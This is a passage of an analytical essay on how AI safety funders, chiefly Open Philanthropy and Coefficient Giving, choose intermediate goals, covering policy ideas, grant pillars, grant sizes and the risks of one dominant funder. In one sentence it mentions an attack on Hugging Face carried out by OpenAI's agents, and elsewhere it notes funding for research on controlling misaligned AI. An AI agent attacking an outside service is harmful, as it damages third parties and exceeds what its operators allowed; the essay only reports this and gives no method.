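| Be able to step in | Security features on chips; ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly |

Several ideas serve more than one goal. For example, security features on chips could let officials shut chips down remotely and check that the chips' owners are following the rules.

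Some of Muehlhauser's ideas were much more modest than others. He suggested a power switch, not connected to any network, that could shut down a cluster quickly. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked one. He noted that the lack of an off switch had worsened a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg. Such a switch would be useful even if AI never became dangerous. Export controls on models were a much bigger step, and might have covered any model trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy. Muehlhauser also wanted some limits on online access, because a rival could use a model's answers to train a smaller one that performed about as well.

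He deliberately left out several popular proposals, including the "US boosting" he had recently turned against. He thought a national research cloud would probably be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerously large models. He agreed that the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal for a new treaty or international body that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to follow, as it had with its 2022 chip export controls.

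Muehlhauser cautioned that the opinions were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas was originally his, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without owning shares. The lack of pay and shares removes the most obvious financial motive, but a director may still come to share the company's views. Licensing could burden Anthropic or protect it from newcomers, so a reader can't infer from the disclosure which way any bias would run.

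Tyler Cowen's remarks, which a reader copied beneath the list, included sharper objections than his complaints about vagueness and subsidies. He thought the chip features amounted to "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned". He also opposed making suppliers of general-purpose technology liable for harm, and objected that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. The surveillance charge seems exaggerated, because Muehlhauser proposed the features for cutting-edge chips, not for everybody's laptop. But a government that could remotely switch off a company's chips would have a lot of power over it, and the list included nothing about who would control that power.

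Other readers wanted to see the arguments. MathiasKB asked for a detailed post on each idea, so that people with different perspectives could criticise it. Vasco Grilo asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of its reasoning. Muehlhauser had already conceded that the post explained little of that reasoning and shouldn't convince anyone.

This was a weakness because critics need to know why a funder favours licensing before they can attack the weakest premise. If they see only the conclusion, they can do little more than disagree. Other people may also adopt the conclusion because a large funder holds it. Another reader, AndreFerretti, set up prediction markets on whether the United States would adopt each idea by 2028. These could help a funder judge which ideas were achievable, but even a perfect forecast of adoption wouldn't help it judge which ideas were good.

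### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was sorting its work on AI safety and security into three pillars, which Berger and Oehlsen call visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means knowing what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. It matters because developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before building it. Work on visibility includes forecasts, journalism about AI, and tests for dangerous skills in biology or hacking. Safeguards are technical and political measures that make the worst outcomes less likely. They range from ways to detect harmful behaviour in a model to laws that require large developers to follow certain safety practices. Capacity means having enough skilled people and effective organisations to work on visibility and safeguards, so the funder pays for fellowships, courses and career advice.

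The pillars are much broader than most of the twelve policy ideas. Nobody can start work on "visibility" without first choosing something narrower, such as incident reports or tests for hacking skills. But the pillars cover useful work that needs no new law, and they are less likely to become obsolete when politics changes.

Two studies of biological weapons, both by groups Open Philanthropy had funded, illustrate funding for visibility. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, by RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Both may be right, because they looked at somewhat different conditions. A funder whose goal is to find out how dangerous the models are should want both results, whereas an advocate for stricter rules would probably have preferred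 only the alarming one.

Open Philanthropy also invited outsiders to propose projects. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance covered six subject areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants could ask for money for research, training programmes, an organisation's general costs or something else. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

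Staff looked first at the applicant's theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. To meet the theory of change criterion, a project needed a plausible way to make a global catastrophe from transformative AI less likely or less severe. Applicants also had to show that they knew how the project might do harm. This is a practical way to deal with sign uncertainty, because a good applicant should see how a proposal could backfire even when a grantmaker who has never worked in the relevant field, such as antitrust law, may not.

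In October 2025 the funder renamed its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had wrongly concluded from the funder's focus on reducing AI risks that it opposed technological progress in general. The funder hoped the new name would help correct this. It also wanted room to fund work on the largest possible benefits of AI. Its priorities stayed the same, and the vast majority of the money still went towards preventing catastrophes. But the new name describes a wider high-level goal, which could eventually affect the choice of intermediate goals. For example, a funder that cares about AI's benefits as well as its risks has to consider the cures that a slowdown would delay.

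### A billion dollars in 2026

The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone. The head of this work said it was urgent because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and because a wave of new donations might soon follow, for which the field would need organisations able to use the money well.

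Four recent grants fit the pillars reasonably well, although some of them serve more than one:

| Pillar | Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and tests that show how fast AI is advancing |
| Safeguards | Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research under Geoffrey Irving |
| Safeguards | Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned |
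| Capacity | Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million at first | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety |

The grant to Resolution, a new organisation, is nearly as large as everything the funder committed to this area in 2024. Epoch's work has already helped with visibility by giving the Institute for Progress independent measurements to compare with Anthropic's own. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the grant to Redwood may improve visibility as well as safeguards.

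The funder has also changed how it finds projects. It had hoped to keep the AI governance call open indefinitely, but Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gave a deadline of 25 January 2026. In May, a staff member explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the teams had closed the call to make time for a different approach. They now increasingly look for an important gap, outline a project to fill it, and recruit someone to lead it. They had been waiting for good applications to fill many of these gaps but had not received them.

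Under the open call, the funder chose the broad goals and applicants proposed the interventions. Now it often chooses a narrow goal and sketches the intervention too. In September it began Project Tailwind, a public search for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* says that aviation has accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, and argues that until recently AI had nothing similar. Founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

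The gaps are often close to the policy ideas of 2023. Those in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* include better incident reporting, software that makes it harder to steal a model, and technology for verifying international treaties on AI. The main difference is that a founder can start building these without waiting for Congress. Verification is also a new addition, since Muehlhauser left new treaties off his 2023 list for lack of a feasible proposal. If the technology worked, it would remove one of the main obstacles to such treaties.

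This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The same member of staff estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money would sit in an account. The funder was short of clear goals in 2021, but by 2026 it had dozens of projects it wanted to see and too few people to set them up. It may have gained strategic clarity, or shorter timelines may have made it more willing to act without it. It is unclear which, because the funder's statements explain little about why it chose each gap.

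Coefficient Giving has made decisions faster by cutting steps. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the first grant to Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. But fewer reviewers are more likely to miss a harmful proposal. If each reviewer independently had a 60 per cent chance of noticing the problem, two people would catch it 84 per cent of the time and four people 97 per cent. The added risk may be acceptable for a grant to mathematicians, but it would be a serious drawback for a campaign to regulate AI or speed it up, where even experienced people disagree about whether success would help.

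The funder also hedges against being wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for it to arrive within the next few years, while the others are organized by theme and allow for a range of dates.

### Funders with other goals

Britain's AI Security Institute organises its Alignment Project fund around the single goal of making advanced AI act as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million and had made its first research grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*), and researchers work in fields as different as economics and cryptography.

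The institute fixes the goal and leaves the methods open, which suits a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Coefficient Giving increasingly specifies the methods too for its chosen gaps, where it has a fairly good idea of what somebody should build. AI companies provide some of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI contributes about a fifth and has promised not to influence which projects receive grants. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as backers. Even if none of them interferes, alignment is an easy goal for an AI company to support, because a model that does what its makers intend is also a better product. A fund for enforcing a slowdown would probably attract fewer donations from AI companies.

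The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies much more on individuals. It asks several people to recommend grants, and each can apply their own view of what matters. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (thezvi, 2025) writes that he spent well over the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. This method is quick and lets in views that a single team might reject, but nobody is responsible for noticing when no one has applied to fill an important gap.

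A donor with a different high-level goal will choose different intermediate ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long been interested in what happens to ordinary people if AI transforms the economy. He gave $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments and helped raise money for it. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that researchers followed 3,000 people on lower incomes for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. Those who received the larger payments gained more freedom over work and housing, but cash alone did not solve problems such as chronic illness.

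Altman has since become less keen on a universal basic income, because he thinks fixed payments may not be enough as AI changes the labour market. In this case, a funder could test an intervention on people before deciding whether to support it more widely. Funders who want to prevent extinction can't run that kind of test. But even Altman's study could not show how cash would work in an economy that AI had already transformed.

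Coefficient Giving pursues more than one high-level goal. In 2026 it offered a separate $10–30 million for work on AI and global health. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), this money was for helping people in poorer countries benefit from AI and avoid its harms, not for building new AI health tools. A proposal to study how AI affects rural clinics might do well there but have no chance under the AI governance call, even if both sets of grantmakers agreed on all the facts.

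A fund's goals can also reflect its staff's expertise. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* rules out biosecurity and nuclear projects unless they involve AI, partly because the fund's staff have little expertise in those areas. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad grants, but it is not evidence that the excluded goals matter less.

### Choosing, delegating and evaluating

Intermediate goals save funders a lot of work in choosing among proposals, because grantmakers can compare proposals that serve the same goal, such as better incident reporting, and reject those that serve none. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down even good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

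If a goal is specific enough to rule out some projects, it also lets the funder delegate. "Increase visibility" would allow almost any research on AI, so the funder would still have to judge each project separately.

Goals are perhaps most useful for evaluation, but only if the funder decides in advance what success would look like. An incident database succeeds if companies report serious problems that outsiders would otherwise have missed, and fails if it only collects newspaper stories. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the money it moves is only a proxy for its real aim, but its September statement has far more about how much it has committed than about what earlier grants changed. Money committed is a proxy rather like school enrolment in the literacy example.

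The $30 million grant to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 shows why the purpose of a grant should be clear beforehand. Forbes India's *Change agents* recalls that OpenAI then professed a strong focus on safety. One commenter on the staff member's post in May 2026 called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. Such reflection would be useful, but hindsight alone is not enough to judge the grant. If the goal was to make OpenAI more careful, an evaluator would have to estimate how careful it would have been without the money. If the money also helped OpenAI grow, the evaluator would have to count any harm caused by faster development against the grant. In 2020 Muehlhauser could only guess that between 35 and 90 per cent of the grant had supported AI governance.

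### When one funder's goals become the field's

Coefficient Giving is much larger than the other funders for which figures are available. It planned to commit about 30 times as much in 2026 as the Alignment Project had available in February. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about its AI recommendations, but each gave far less. Its staff have noted that some organisations want a wider range of funders but struggle to find them because other money is scarcer. If Coefficient Giving stops funding work on a goal, the people doing that work may therefore have no other source of funding.

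Whether more funders would be better depends on whether it is worse to reject a good goal or to fund a harmful one. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good goal, and the same chance of wrongly accepting a harmful one. With five independent funders instead of one, the chance that the good goal gets no money falls from 30 to 0.24 per cent, but the chance that the harmful goal gets funded rises from 30 to 83 per cent. Having many funders is therefore good for research and training, where a mistake mostly wastes money, but less clearly good for goals that could increase the risk.

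Funders are not fully independent of one another, since they read the same posts and hire from the same small group. Coefficient Giving has tried to counter this by paying for criticism. It held a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk, and the top prize went to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged Coefficient Giving's thinking. Publishing its reasons for choosing its goals would also help, because other funders could then reject the reasons they found weak.

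A dominant funder can also change how people describe their work. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with its perspective on AI would probably improve their odds, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. In 2026 a staff member said that grants that come from applications often involve "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". A grantmaker who has seen hundreds of projects may well improve a proposal this way. But a researcher who wants to study bias in hiring software could also learn to call it "visibility into AI risks" and then do the same research. The funder would think it had bought progress towards its goal, and the field would look more united than it was.

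Grantmakers can test whether a project serves an intermediate goal by asking what the applicant would do differently if the goal changed. If the answer is nothing, the project probably serves some other purpose. It may still deserve money, but from a funder who shares that purpose. Grantmakers can also judge a renewal by what the grantee found or built, rather than by how well the new application matches current priorities.

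The source of the money creates a further problem. Most of Coefficient Giving's funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. Other money may come from people who became rich through AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of donations depended on two companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

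Giving the profits to charity removes most of the donors' personal interest in Anthropic's success, but the charitable budget still grows with the company. If such a funder supported a slowdown that worked, it might have less to give away. It may also lose much of its money at once if AI companies' shares collapse. Chen asks how likely the shares are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, and one person he consulted cited an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude. Another pointed out that money for AI safety might be worth less in that case, since there would be less danger to prevent if progress had stalled. But a change of government policy or a loss of investors' confidence could also cause a crash while the systems remained dangerous, and a three-year programme of safety research would then lose its funding while it was still needed.
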